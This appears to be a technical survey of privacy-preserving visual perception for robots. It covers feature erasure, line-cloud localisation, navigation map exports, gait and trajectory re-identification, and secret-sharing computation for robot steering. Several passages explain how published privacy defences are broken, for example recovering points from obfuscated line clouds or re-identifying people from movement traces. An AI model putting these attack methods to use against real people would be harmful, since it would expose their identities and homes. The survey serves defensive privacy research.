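Defences against reconstruction have sometimes failed soon after publication. Some robots locate themselves by sending descriptions of small image patches to a server, which compares them with a map. An attacker can use these descriptions to rebuild the picture. *Privacy-Preserving Image Features via Adversarial Affine Subspace Embeddings* (Dusmanu, Schönberger and colleagues, 2020) proposes hiding each description among decoys. The robot sends a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the true description and several false ones, and the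 server measures distances between these shapes. In the paper's experiments, this made private information much harder to recover. *LDP-Feat* (Pittaluga and Zhuang, 2023) then presented two attacks that approximately recover the true descriptions, and from them private content in the image. It proposes using local differential privacy instead, because its limit on leakage holds however strong the attack is, and reports that localisation still works well.

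### Removing a direction from a vector

Retraining a large encoder is expensive, and a building that buys a finished one may not be able to do it. Linear erasure instead edits the vectors that the encoder produces. Let u be a direction of length one along which the vectors of different people differ. The amount of u in a vector z is u·z, and erasure subtracts it:

z′ = z − (u·z) u

For example, take u = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0). Then u·z = 0.6, and the edited vector is

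(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The result has no component along u, since 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0. If Maria's average vector is (1, 0) and her colleague's is (1.6, 0.8), which is one unit further along u, both averages become (0.64, −0.48).

This may make the robot worse at its task. If the task network relies on the first number, what would have been a change of 1 in that number is now a change of only 0.64. A task that depended entirely on u would become impossible.

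Identity usually affects many directions in the feature space. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the private attribute, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats until new linear classifiers fail. LEACE (2023) needs only one step, using the averages and spread of the data to calculate the smallest edit that removes everything a linear predictor could use.

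Neither method is designed to remove nonlinear information. In the earlier example with pairs of 1 and −1, Maria's vectors and her colleague's both average (0, 0), so LEACE would remove nothing. An attacker could still identify both women by multiplying the two numbers in each vector.

### An audit of four encoders

George and colleagues, who work for the identity-verification company Persona, tested whether linear erasure can hide identity in general-purpose encoders. They say that privacy law keeps many businesses from using face recognition, and that this creates demand for encoders that can find reused or doctored images without being biometric. Identity-verification companies would benefit if such encoders were found to contain little identity information.

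The study examined CLIP, DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and SSCD, an encoder that finds copies of images. It also included two face recognisers, ArcFace and AdaFace, for comparison. The photographs came from CelebA and a second celebrity collection, VGGFace2, with 20 pictures of each person.

Their erasure method averages the vectors of each person's pictures and subtracts the average over all people. It then finds the r directions in which the results differ most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, the edited vector is

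z′ = (I − UUᵀ) z

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The method then rescales z′ to length one. George and colleagues removed 256 directions from DINOv2's vectors and 192 from each of the others. For CLIP, whose vectors have 512 numbers, that is more than a third of all directions.

They used 320 people to calculate the projection and to train the attacker, another 80 to choose the attacker's threshold and 80 more for the test, with no overlap. The main attacker was a linear map that brings pictures of the same person closer together and moves others apart. It accepted two pictures as the same person if their mapped vectors were similar enough, with a target false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000. When the attacker had 16 pictures of each training person, it accepted the following shares of same-person pairs:

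| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | not tested | 79.6% | not tested |
| AdaFace | 94.2% | not tested | 66.1% | not tested |

Erasure usually lowers acceptance, the share of same-person pairs that pass, for the general-purpose encoders. With CLIP on CelebA, 10.2% to 15.4% of these pairs still passed, depending on the number of pictures and which collection supplied the projection. The paper's statement that acceptance falls to "low single digits" on both collections is therefore wrong for CLIP.

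Small differences in the table mean little, because the test sets were too small for such a strict rate. The CelebA test had about 6,400 pairs of different people, so one wrong acceptance is a rate of 1.6 in 10,000. One or two unusually similar strangers can change the result. An appendix to the paper reports what appears to be the same CLIP test on CelebA, but with acceptance falling from 7.3% to 3.5% instead of from 19.8% to 13.0%. In one VGGFace2 test, a projection calculated from CelebA raised CLIP's acceptance rate from 3.5% to 13.0%.

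A rate of 13% may also be enough for an attacker with many frames. If someone appears in 40 frames and each has an independent 13% chance of matching a stored picture of them, the chance of at least one match is 99.6%. With 19 colleagues in the gallery and a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of any false match across those 40 frames is only about 7%. Frames from one walk down the corridor are far from independent, so the real success rate would be lower. The audit compared only single pictures, so it cannot show how much lower.

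### What the audit says about other attackers

George and colleagues describe their method as a certificate against linear attackers. The argument is that if two people's average vectors are the same after projection, no weighted sum of the vectors' entries can separate those averages. But the averages of 320 people can differ in up to 319 directions, and the projection removes at most 256, so some linear differences can remain even among the people used to calculate the projection. For everyone else, the method relies on their differences lying in the same directions.

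As evidence that they do, the paper reports that the directions from the two collections are almost perfectly aligned, with a cosine above 0.99 for the best-matching pair. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random sets of 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space would contain a pair with a cosine of about 0.97. The tests in which a projection from one collection protected the other are better evidence, although the results for CLIP varied a lot.

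The certificate does not cover nonlinear attackers, so George and colleagues also trained a small network with two hidden layers. On CelebA, its acceptance rate for CLIP fell from 26.9% before the projection to 0.5% after it, and on VGGFace2 it accepted no same-person pairs after projection. The linear attacker still reached 13.0% on the same edited CelebA vectors, so the network probably failed to learn the identity information that remained in them. On VGGFace2, the network was weaker than the linear attacker even before projection, with 2.3% for CLIP compared with 14.1%. The researchers say that a more expressive model with enough data might recover identity.

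They then tried to reconstruct faces with four published attacks:

- DiffMI searches among the faces that a diffusion model, a type of image generator, can produce.
- ALSUV searches in a similar way with a different generator.
- Vec2Face trains a generator to produce a face with a given vector.
- Bob calculates a face from similarity scores with 99 reference pictures.

An attack counted as successful if a separate face recogniser matched the reconstruction to the real person. Between 67% and 100% of attempts succeeded on vectors from face recognisers. For the four general-purpose encoders, at most 9% succeeded, and the projection made little difference. With CLIP, for example, Bob succeeded in 6.0% of attempts before the projection and 6.5% after it.

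Some of these few successes may be accidental, because the researchers set the matching threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. That is usually much more lenient than allowing 1 false match in 10,000. On the other hand, Bob used a decoder built for face recognisers' vectors with every encoder, so its poor results with CLIP are weak evidence of safety. Vec2Face was a fairer test because the researchers trained a separate generator for each general-purpose encoder. None of the four attacks tried to recover clothing or the room, which Chen and colleagues had partly managed to describe from CLIP's vectors.

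The edited vectors remained useful for other tasks. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, a linear classifier's accuracy was 100.7% of the original with CLIP, 99.2% with DINOv2, 93.5% with DINOv3 and 83.3% with SSCD. SSCD is meant for finding copied images rather than recognising objects, and it still ranked the right image first 95.0% as often as before. LEACE preserved about as much usefulness, but the audit gives no acceptance rates for it, so it doesn't show which method hides identity better. The audit also doesn't show how well a robot could steer with the edited vectors.

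Another result suggests that the projection removes information about more than faces. The researchers compared a photograph with one of the same person in different surroundings and one of a different face in the same surroundings. Before projection, the general-purpose encoders tended to give more similar vectors to the photographs with the same surroundings. Projection increased the similarity between photographs of the same person relative to those with the same surroundings. George and colleagues describe this as correcting the encoders' excessive reliance on background. The shift may occur because several of a celebrity's pictures often come from the same event, so their average vector describes the background as well as the face. Removing background information would not protect anyone's identity in the corridor, where everyone has the same background.

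### A camera with a mathematical promise

Some developers claim far more than these experiments can support. TeleAI, a research institute of China Telecom, designed the camera in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* to detect falls, smoking or bullying in places such as restrooms, changing rooms and hospital wards. According to the paper, the camera's nonlinear network and added noise make images "mathematically unreconstructable".

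The paper contains no theorem to support this. It does not state how much noise the camera adds, and none of the equations describing the system include noise. It also reports no attack, no measurement of identification and no accuracy for recognising behaviour. Being complicated does not make a nonlinear network irreversible, as the reconstructions from ArcFace's vectors show.

The detailed design gives a better reason to expect some privacy. The camera finds each person, records the positions of their joints and erases their pixels from the picture. It then draws a stick figure in the same place and computes a vector from the result. If the erasure is complete, the vector cannot contain the person's face, because the encoder never received it. This protection does not depend on adding noise and would hold against any attacker.

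However, it covers only what the camera erases. The paper's introduction says that only vectors leave the device, but the design also sends everyone's joint positions, the time, and the background as an ordinary image file. The joint positions reveal body proportions and posture. The background shows whatever the software fails to recognise as part of a person, so protection depends on the software's error rate, which the paper does not report. If the software misses someone for a single frame, the camera sends a clear picture of them. Mirrors are a particular risk in restrooms and changing rooms, because the software might erase a person and leave their reflection.

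## Maps, depth and movement: what navigation data still reveal

An outside service can help a robot navigate without receiving camera images or vectors computed from them. The robot recognises its surroundings on board and sends only what the service needs, such as a map of the clear floor space, the outlines of objects or the position of a target. Engineers can inspect this data to check that it contains no faces. The data may still reveal which home the robot is in and the objects in it, and if it shows people moving, their movements may be enough to recognise them.

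### Three maps that guide a robot equally well

In September 2026, Xu and Ayday published measurements of how much these exports reveal. Their framework, Task-Functional Perception Distillation, builds a separate export for each task. They tested it on 120 household scenes of four room types in the AI2-THOR simulator. They trained the attacks on 80 scenes, chose the best version of each attack using another 20, and reported results on the last 20.

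The navigation comparison covered three exports, none of which names any object. The metric map gives the true position and size of the free floor. The normalised map keeps the floor's shape but removes the origin and scale, so a small room and a large one with the same proportions look alike. The topological map has no coordinates and lists only which places are connected.

The robot reached its destination in all 1,000 trials with each of the three maps. The average path ratio, which compares the robot's path with the simulator's graph of reachable floor, was 0.898 for each map. These results are unsurprising because all three maps keep the connections between places, which a planner can use to find a route.

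The maps differed much more in what attackers could do with them. In the main test, the attacker had one export from each of the 20 test scenes and had to identify which scene an altered copy of one export came from. Xu and Ayday call the success rate linkability. Two other attacks inferred the type of room and whether it contained privacy-sensitive objects. Both were scored by macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all possible answers so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

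| Export | Linkability | Room type | Private objects | Linkability, second set of homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| metric map | 0.970 | 0.736 | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| normalised map | 0.532 | 0.479 | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| topological map | 0.782 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.497 |
| guessing | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 | 0.050 |

In the first set of scenes, the topological map was easier to link than the normalised map, even though it contains the least explicit information about space. The pattern of connections can itself be distinctive, for example if a room has an unusual number of dead ends.

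Xu and Ayday repeated the navigation test on 120 computer-generated houses from ProcTHOR, many of which may have several rooms. The metric map was the easiest to link in both sets. The normalised and topological maps swapped order, but the difference between them in the ProcTHOR houses was small enough to be chance. Removing the scale and origin therefore looks like an easy way to make a map harder to link if the robot doesn't need them, but neither the normalised nor the topological map is reliably better than the other.

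How well the metric map appeared to hide private objects depended heavily on the attack. The first attack used only part of the export and scored 0.405, worse than guessing, which on its own would have suggested that the map hid these objects. When the researchers let the attack use the whole layout, it scored 0.928. With 20 test rooms, these scores correspond to ten wrong answers and one wrong answer, respectively.

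These results concern homes, and none of the attacks tried to identify a person. Linkability would let a service discover that two anonymous accounts belong to the same household, but the contractor in the corridor example would learn nothing new, because it already knows which building it serves. The test linked altered copies of the same export, with 30% of some features removed and 10% noise added to the numbers. On a real second visit, somebody may have moved the chairs or shut a door, and the robot may have explored a different part of the room, so the study doesn't show how often a service could recognise a home weeks later. Xu and Ayday also didn't test an attacker who combines many exports from one home, which a service with stored logs could do.

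### Boxes without labels and targets without names

A service that checks for collisions needs the size and position of every obstacle, but not its name. Xu and Ayday exported each obstacle as a plain box. An attacker can still guess that a tall, deep box against a wall is a fridge. Their attacker inferred the objects' categories with a macro-F1 of 0.704 across about 90 categories, while always guessing the most frequent category would have scored 0.0016.

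Rounding every coordinate and dimension to one decimal place lowered the attacker's score to 0.556, but it also lowered the score for detecting collisions from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker still inferred the type of room perfectly. The score for private objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928, but with 20 rooms that is a difference of one correct answer, so it isn't evidence that rounding makes things worse.

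The clearest success came from hiding what the robot is looking for. If someone asks for their medication, the robot can identify the object on board and tell the outside planner only which region to drive to. Replacing the target's name with a region lowered the attacker's score for inferring the target's category from 1.000 to 0.077, while the robot still succeeded in 99.5% of attempts. Coordinates, an anonymous number and a point in the route graph worked about as well, with scores of 0.094, 0.094 and 0.053. All four scores were still above the 0.005 expected from guessing.

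However, the planner also needs the layout of the room. With all five ways of naming the target, attackers inferred the room type with a score of 0.644 and private objects with a score of 0.913. The data sent to the planner may not reveal that the robot is fetching medication, but they can often reveal that it is in a bathroom. A robot that has to pick up the object may need to export more about the object's shape and orientation, a case Xu and Ayday did not test.

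### Hiding the points of a map on lines

A robot must locate itself before it can follow a map. In visual localisation, a server compares data from the robot's camera with a stored model of the building and returns the camera's pose, meaning its position and the direction it faces. The model is usually a cloud of 3D points, each with a description of the surface there. A neural network can reconstruct a detailed picture of the room from these points and descriptions.

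Speciale, Schönberger and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Preserving Image-Based Localization*, tried to prevent this by hiding where the points are. They replaced each point with a line through it in a random direction, and stored only the resulting line cloud. Each point could be anywhere along its line, so an attacker can't simply draw the cloud and feed it to the network.

The server can still find the camera's pose, which has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. Matching a spot in the image to a known point gives two equations, so three matches are enough to narrow the pose down to a few candidates. Matching the spot to a line gives only one equation, so the server needs six matches.

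The 2019 paper already listed some weaknesses. If someone obtains two line clouds of the same room with different random directions, the two lines for each point cross at that point. Successfully locating a camera also reveals to the server the positions of the points it used. A dense line cloud might show the structure of the scene, but Speciale and colleagues believed that the sparse clouds used in practice were quite robust, and suggested removing more lines as a defence.

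Chelani, Kahl and Sattler (2021), in *How Privacy-Preserving are Line Clouds?*, then recovered the points from a single line cloud. Points on the same object lie close together, so their lines pass close to each other near the object, even though they diverge elsewhere. The attack uses the spacing of the lines to work out which ones belong to neighbouring points, then looks for the position on each line that agrees best with its neighbours.

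Later designers made the lines less random. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Paired Point Lifting for Enhanced Privacy Preserving Visual Localization*, drew each line through two points, which makes the cloud sparser and leaves the attacker unsure which description belongs to which point. Others used planes, or swapped coordinates between pairs of points. Chelani, Benbihi and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscation Based Privacy Preserving Representations are Recoverable Using Neighborhood Information*, devised one attack that works on all of these. It estimates the hidden point as

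x̂ = the x on the point's own line for which Σ_j d(x, line j) is smallest

where the sum runs over the lines of neighbouring points and d is the distance from x to the line. To find the neighbours, the attacker trains a network to predict which descriptions tend to occur close together, as those of two corners of the same window do. The server needs the descriptions for localisation, so the designer can't just delete them. Some of the predicted neighbours will be wrong, and the attack therefore tries many small groups of them.

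In *Revisiting Geometric Obfuscation with Dual Convergent Lines*, Kim, Moon and Hong (2026) worked out the answer for a flat image when the attacker minimises squared distances. Let t_j be the place where neighbour j's line crosses the point's own line, measured from the true point, and let θ_j be the angle at which they cross. The error of the estimate is

t = Σ_j sin²θ_j · t_j / Σ_j sin²θ_j

Suppose one neighbour crosses at a right angle, 2 pixels to the right of the true point, and another crosses at 30 degrees, 3 pixels to the left. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the estimate is (2 − 0.75)/1.25 = 1 pixel off. More neighbours usually reduce the error. With 20 correctly identified neighbours per point, the average error in Kim and colleagues' tests was 5 to 6 pixels for random lines and 10 to 12 for swapped coordinates.

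Their own design exploits the formula. It draws a line from every point in the left half of the image to the middle of the top edge, and from every point in the right half to the middle of the bottom edge. The lines of most neighbours therefore meet at the edge, where the attack wrongly places the points. Near the centre, lines from the two halves are almost parallel, so the estimate becomes unstable. The average error rose to between 330 and 800 pixels.

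The new lines make the robot's position estimates less accurate. On daytime photographs of Aachen, the server located 86.5% of images to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees using ordinary points, 79.9% using random lines and 41.0% using the new lines. At night, the figure for the new lines was only 13.3%. The new lines may also be vulnerable to other attacks, because each one still gives the exact direction of a feature from a known place on the edge. A network trained on such directions and the accompanying descriptions might recover a picture without estimating any crossings.

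Hiding the stored map doesn't limit what the server's answers reveal. Chelani, Sattler and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker can learn details of a scene just by querying the localisation service and examining the poses it returns.

### Outlines instead of pictures

Another way to locate a camera is to send a segmentation, a version of the image that divides it into regions and gives each a label. It keeps the shape of a painting but not what the painting shows. *Can we make NeRF-based visual localization privacy-preserving?* (2025) describes a system that works in four steps:

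1. The robot computes a label for each pixel and one vector for the whole image, and sends both to the server.
2. The server finds the stored image with the most similar vector and uses that image's pose as a first guess.
3. From a 3D model of the building, it computes which labels a camera in that pose would see.
4. It adjusts the pose until the computed labels agree with the robot's labels as well as possible.

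The labels have to be detailed enough to distinguish one place from another. In *Gaussian Splatting Feature Fields for Privacy-Preserving Visual Localization* (2025), a system with 84 kinds of label located cameras more reliably than one with 34, particularly in large and complex scenes. But an attacker may also learn more about the room from finer labels.

Panek, Beliansky and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation*, found that a server can locate obscured images without a special system. They drew only the borders of the regions in each image and gave the line drawings to an existing program that matches photographs. On another version of the Aachen collection, the program located 74.0% of the line drawings to within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, compared with 84.7% of ordinary daytime photographs. Indoors, it located 79.6% of the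 drawings to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees, compared with 43.4% for SegLoc, an earlier system based on labels.

Blacking out only people, vehicles, screens, signs and similar objects hardly affected accuracy, because the buildings around them are more useful for finding a position. This approach requires a list of everything that is private and a detector for each item. Turning the whole image into a drawing doesn't require such a list, but large lettering can remain visible. Panek and colleagues used a text detector to remove the lettering, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

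The paper does not measure how private the drawings are. It argues that many different pictures have the same outlines, so nobody can recover eye colour or a book's title from the outlines alone. It also acknowledges that an outline can reveal the type of a car or a person's gender, and that several views of the same person can add detail. Someone with access to the server might also reconstruct the room in three dimensions.

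In *Vulnerability of privacy preserving visual localization against diffusion based attacks*, Pietrantoni, Sattler and Csurka trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from several kinds of protected localisation data. The generator recovered substantially more sensitive information from some kinds than from others. Kim and colleagues cite this attack as evidence that segmentations leak information, but they also think segmentations hide fine detail better than random lines do.

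The whole-image vector may be a greater risk than the outlines. Panek and colleagues compute this vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, from the original photograph, and consider it unlikely that anyone could recover more from it than the type of scene. But Chen and colleagues recovered the names of objects from the whole-image vectors of several other encoders, so a designer should test this vector as well.

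### A guarantee for live video

Some services need actual video, for instance to let a remote worker help a stuck robot. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception*, hide selected objects in each frame before it leaves the robot and calculate a minimum probability that none was missed. The user writes a rule in formal logic, such as "whenever there is a person, no face is visible". A detector looks for the objects in the rule, and the program blurs or blacks them out until the rule holds with at least the probability the user requested.

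Detectors are often too confident, so the researchers first run theirs on labelled images. From its mistakes there, they calculate how likely a detection with a given confidence score is to be correct. This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into error rates. For a video of k frames, the guarantee is

G_k = G_{k−1} × p_k

where p_k is the minimum probability that frame k obeys the rule. If the guarantee was 0.8 and the new frame has a p_k of 0.7, it falls to 0.56.

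The guaranteed probability can never recover once it falls, which limits the guarantee to short videos. Even if every frame obeys the rule with a probability of 99.9%, the guarantee drops below 80% after 224 frames. Choi and colleagues' program processes about 14 frames per second on a graphics processor when it looks for one kind of object, so it reaches that point in about 16 seconds. At 99.99% per frame, it gets there in less than three minutes, while the robot in the building works all day.

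The guarantee also depends on detecting the object that the program is supposed to hide, because a face that the detector misses stays in the video. The calculation assumes that the labelled images come from the same kind of scenes as the robot's video. An error rate measured in offices may be wrong in a hospital where people wear masks, and the formula would not show this.

In tests on videos that Choi and colleagues assembled from separate photographs, the program hid an average of 97% of the people. On images from car cameras, it consistently hid more than 80% of the objects the rule covered, such as number plates. But an attacker may need only one frame that it missed. A wheeled robot behaved the same with and without the program, and still stopped for pedestrians whose faces were hidden, because their bodies remained visible.

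### What people consider private

The first of two user studies in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* asked 62 people what they would want a robot to see. About two thirds would not let a robot scan everything in their private rooms, and 78% were uncomfortable with it taking clear images of private information. Participants preferred a camera that records at low resolution to one that takes a sharp picture and blurs it afterwards. For faces and identity cards, most found 32 by 32 pixels or fewer acceptable, and tended to prefer 16 by 16 or fewer.

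Participants more often thought that depth images and segmentations protect privacy, while 77% found ordinary colour pictures intrusive.

In the second study, on how resolution should change with distance, participants also judged when private information became unreadable. By that standard, they accepted the same resolution at about one metre as at three, and wanted a lower one only at 30 to 45 centimetres. Participants in both studies were mostly young adults, and they viewed still pictures on a screen, not a robot in their own home.

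Designers can use such studies to learn what will make people comfortable, but not what a computer can infer. Software can recognise people from a depth image or an outline, though to most people even a colleague looks anonymous in either.

### Recognising a walk, a body or a coat

Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. The usual input is a sequence of silhouettes, images in which the person's pixels are white and all others are black. A network turns the sequence into a vector and compares it with the vectors of known people, just as a face recogniser does. The silhouettes show height, build, posture and the swing of the arms and legs, though not the face, skin colour or pattern on a shirt.

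Lidar can also be used to recognise people by their walk. Many robots avoid obstacles with lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses. In *LidarGait*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2023) used a lidar sensor and a camera to record 1,050 people walking with bags, umbrellas or different clothes, and kept the recordings of more than half of them for testing. They turned the lidar measurements into depth images and trained a network on them. The network ranked the right person first in about 87% of searches, compared with about 76% for the best method that used silhouettes from the camera. A building that replaces its cameras with lidar to protect privacy may therefore make people easier to recognise by their walk.

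Whether an export can be used to recognize people by their gait depends on how detailed it is and how often the robot sends it. A step takes about half a second, so a depth video with ten frames a second can show how a person's legs move, but a floor map that shows each person as a blob and changes once a second can't. Depth cameras that hide faces, such as the one Tasneem and colleagues built, therefore need testing against gait recognition as well as face recognition.

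In ordinary video, clothes and bodies are often enough to identify people, as Wu and colleagues found when they blacked out the faces in their videos. Choi and colleagues' rule about faces would leave this information in place.

People are much harder to re-identify after they change their clothes. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, trained a network to ignore clothing and tested it on 71 people. It ranked the right person first in every search when people wore the same clothes in both pictures, but in only about 55% of searches when they had changed, which is still far above the 1.4% expected from guessing. In the corridor, an attacker could therefore follow someone by their clothes through a working day, but would need their face, body shape or walk to connect one day with the next.

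### Where someone goes

Suppose the export contains only dots on a floor plan, one for each person. The dots don't show faces, bodies or gaits, but one person's dots taken together show where they were and when.

Movement traces are often unique. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location only to the nearest antenna and hour. Four random points from a person's trace were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data ten times as coarse would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth, since uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution.

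A larger dataset offers little protection either. In *The Risk of Re-identification Remains High Even in Country-Scale Location Datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each point that an attacker knows about someone also fits a fraction q of the other traces, and that these coincidences are independent. Among N other people, the number whose traces fit all k known points is then on average

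N × qᵏ

With 10,000 people and q = 0.1, four points leave one other candidate on average, and five leave 0.1. With 20 people and the same q, two points leave 0.2. Colleagues who arrive together and attend the same meetings have similar traces, so an attacker in an office may need more points.

An attacker can identify whose movements a trace records by comparing it with a meeting calendar or, as with linked camera sightings, with door-card records. The start and end of a trace can also identify someone, because many people begin and end the day at their own desk. The rest of the trace then shows when that person took breaks and whom they met.

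The designer can make this harder by not numbering the people on the map, so that each update contains only a new set of dots. An attacker can often still link the dots into traces. People walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so if the service receives a map every second and two people are five metres apart, each new dot can belong to only one of them. The traces become ambiguous when people meet, or when people leave the camera's view and one of them returns. If the map shows only one dot, as it may in a quiet corridor at night, the trace is unambiguous.

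## Encrypted computation that reveals only the task's answer

A routing service can study a vector, a line drawing or a set of dots on a floor plan if it receives one. Cryptography lets the camera's owner avoid exporting anything readable. In multiparty computation, several parties follow a protocol to compute an agreed function without showing each other their inputs. Here, the owner of the ceiling camera and the owner of the robot compute the robot's next move together, using numbers that look random to each of them, and the computation reveals only the move.

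### Splitting a number into random shares

Suppose one number in the camera's representation is 37. The camera's software picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 80, and looks for a second number that brings the total to 37 when counting starts again at 0 after 100. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 101. The second number is 58, because

80 + 58 = 138 = 101 + 37

The camera keeps 80 and sends 58 to the robot. These two numbers are shares of the secret, and the technique is called secret sharing. The robot learns nothing about the secret from 58, however much computing power it has. For each possible secret from 0 to 100, exactly one value of the camera's share goes with 58, and the camera was equally likely to pick any of these values.

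The two parties can still calculate with the secret. If the next layer of the network multiplies this feature by a public weight of 3, each party multiplies its own share:

3 × 80 = 240, which is 38 modulo 101
3 × 58 = 174, which is 73 modulo 101

The new shares add up to 111, which is 10 modulo 101. Multiplying the secret directly gives the same result, since 3 × 37 is also 111. To add two secrets, each party adds its shares of them. The parties can therefore compute any weighted sum with public weights without exchanging messages.

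Real systems use a much larger modulus so that totals do not wrap round by accident. They also scale decimals up to whole numbers, which loses a little precision. With five parties, the software splits each number into five shares, and any four of them look random.

### Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers

Multiplying two secrets is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the product contains the term x₁y₂, and neither party can compute it alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, with each party holding only shares of all three. The parties publish e = x − a and d = y − b. Because a and b are random, e and d reveal nothing about x and y. The product is then

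xy = c + e·b + d·a + e·d

and every term is either a public number or a public number times a shared one. For x = 37 and y = 5, with a = 20 and b = 9, c is 180, or 79 modulo 101. The parties publish e = 17 and d = −4, and the formula gives 79 + 153 − 80 − 68 = 84. This is correct, because 37 × 5 = 185, which is 84 modulo 101.

Each multiplication needs a new triple and an exchange of messages. The parties can generate the triples themselves with another protocol, or a helper can hand them out, which is faster. But the helper knows a, and both parties know e, so a helper who colludes with either party can add a and e to recover x.

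Comparisons cost the most. Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Neither party can tell from its share whether the secret is positive. The parties have to convert their shares into shares of individual bits, run a circuit of logical operations to find the sign, and convert the result back. Lee, Arastehfard and colleagues (2025), in *SecureV2X*, give the number of message rounds for adding up the shares in the first conversion as

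log₂(number of parties) × log₂(number of bits)

which is six rounds for two parties and 64-bit numbers. In each round, the parties wait for messages to arrive, so a deep network can spend most of its time waiting. Exponentials and logarithms are even more awkward because the parties can only approximate them through additions and multiplications.

### Steering a robot with other people's cameras

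Lu and colleagues limited this overhead by encrypting only the last part of the calculation. Each camera owner runs the encoder on its own computer, without encryption, and gets 32 numbers. The robot does the same with its own view, and also turns its map, which includes its position and destination, into another 128 numbers. The camera owners and the robot then split their numbers into shares. An action network takes all 288 numbers as shares and produces a score for each of the five moves. The network has only four layers and about 46,000 weights, which are not secret.

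The researchers first trained the encoders without encryption. They then froze them and trained a new action network from scratch under the protocol. Training this network took three days on one graphics processor, compared with a day and a half for the unencrypted system. Their first loss function used logarithms and failed to converge, so they minimised the squared error instead.

Their simulated world, called Obstacle World, has 12 map layouts and places one to three obstacles of random shape and colour in the lanes. In half of the worlds, an obstacle blocks the shortest route. The success rates were:

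| Information used | Detour needed | No detour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| map only | 64.3% | 77.5% | 74.0% |
| map and the robot's own view | 64.5% | 79.7% | 72.0% |
| all cameras, encrypted, two parties | 93.6% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| all cameras, encrypted, five parties | 94.3% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| all cameras, unencrypted | 95.2% | 99.5% | 97.1% |

Encryption lowered overall success by at most half a percentage point. Even this could be chance, because the researchers generated 2,250 new random worlds for each test. The 74.0% success rate for the map alone is less certain, because the paper also counts 1,309 failures in 4,500 trials for this model, which would be 70.9%. Either way, the cameras raised success by more than 20 percentage points. But the encrypted networks steered into walls more often, 16 and 21 times in 4,500 trials, compared with twice for the unencrypted one.

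On a graphics processor, the action network took 0.00028 seconds for a batch of 100 decisions without encryption, 0.15 seconds with two parties and 0.42 seconds with five. The encrypted runs took about 500 and 1,500 times as long, but that is still fast enough for a delivery robot. However, Lu and colleagues say the delay and bandwidth of real long-distance connections are an important obstacle to using the system. They designed it for fixed cameras and scenes where only the robot moves, so its success rate in a corridor full of walking people is unknown.

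### Who can still recognise a face

Lu and colleagues claim that their representation can be used only for navigation. This is true of the shares that each party receives if at least one party keeps its shares to itself and all parties follow the protocol. It holds even if the parties try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

The researchers also tested the claim by training a linear classifier to detect whether a camera could see an obstacle. It was right 93.6% of the time with the camera's original vector and 49.7% of the time with the encrypted one, where guessing gives 50%. The encrypted result was almost guaranteed because the shares are random by design, so the test mainly checks for programming errors. The result with the original vector shows that the vector is quite readable to anyone who recombines the shares. The test did not involve faces, and Obstacle World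 contains no people.

The condition about keeping shares secret is easier to meet because the owner of each image is one of the parties and has good reason to protect its own share. Without that share, the other four cannot reconstruct the owner's vector. But the protection disappears if the building's management also runs the robot, or if all parties rent computers from one hosting company that can read their memory.

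A more serious gap is that every camera owner still has its own raw images. In the two-party version, one party owns all the fixed cameras, and the paper's example is the government. The protocol hides the cameras' images from the robot and the robot's position and destination from the government, but it doesn't stop the government from running face recognition on all four cameras. With five parties, each owner can run it only on the people in front of its own camera.

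The protocol is not specific to navigation. It hides a function's inputs but does not restrict which function is computed. If the parties agreed to replace the action network with one that compares the vectors with a staff gallery, the same software would run it, and the shares would look just as random as before. The protocol does give the camera's owner a veto, because the routing contractor cannot compute anything new unless the owner takes part. To use this veto, the owner has to know what the network computes, which is hard to tell from 46,000 weights. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware of which software it is running, can show that nobody has swapped the network since the owner approved it.

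The answers can also reveal more than intended. Lu and colleagues point out that a user who asks for routes to every possible destination can work out where the obstacles are. In the corridor, many of the obstacles are people. They say a user could learn nothing beyond these locations, but they do not prove it, and there is reason to doubt it. According to their formula, adding up the final shares gives all five scores, not only the best move. The robot's owner also controls 160 of the 288 inputs and can enter any numbers, because the protocol does not check that they describe a real view.

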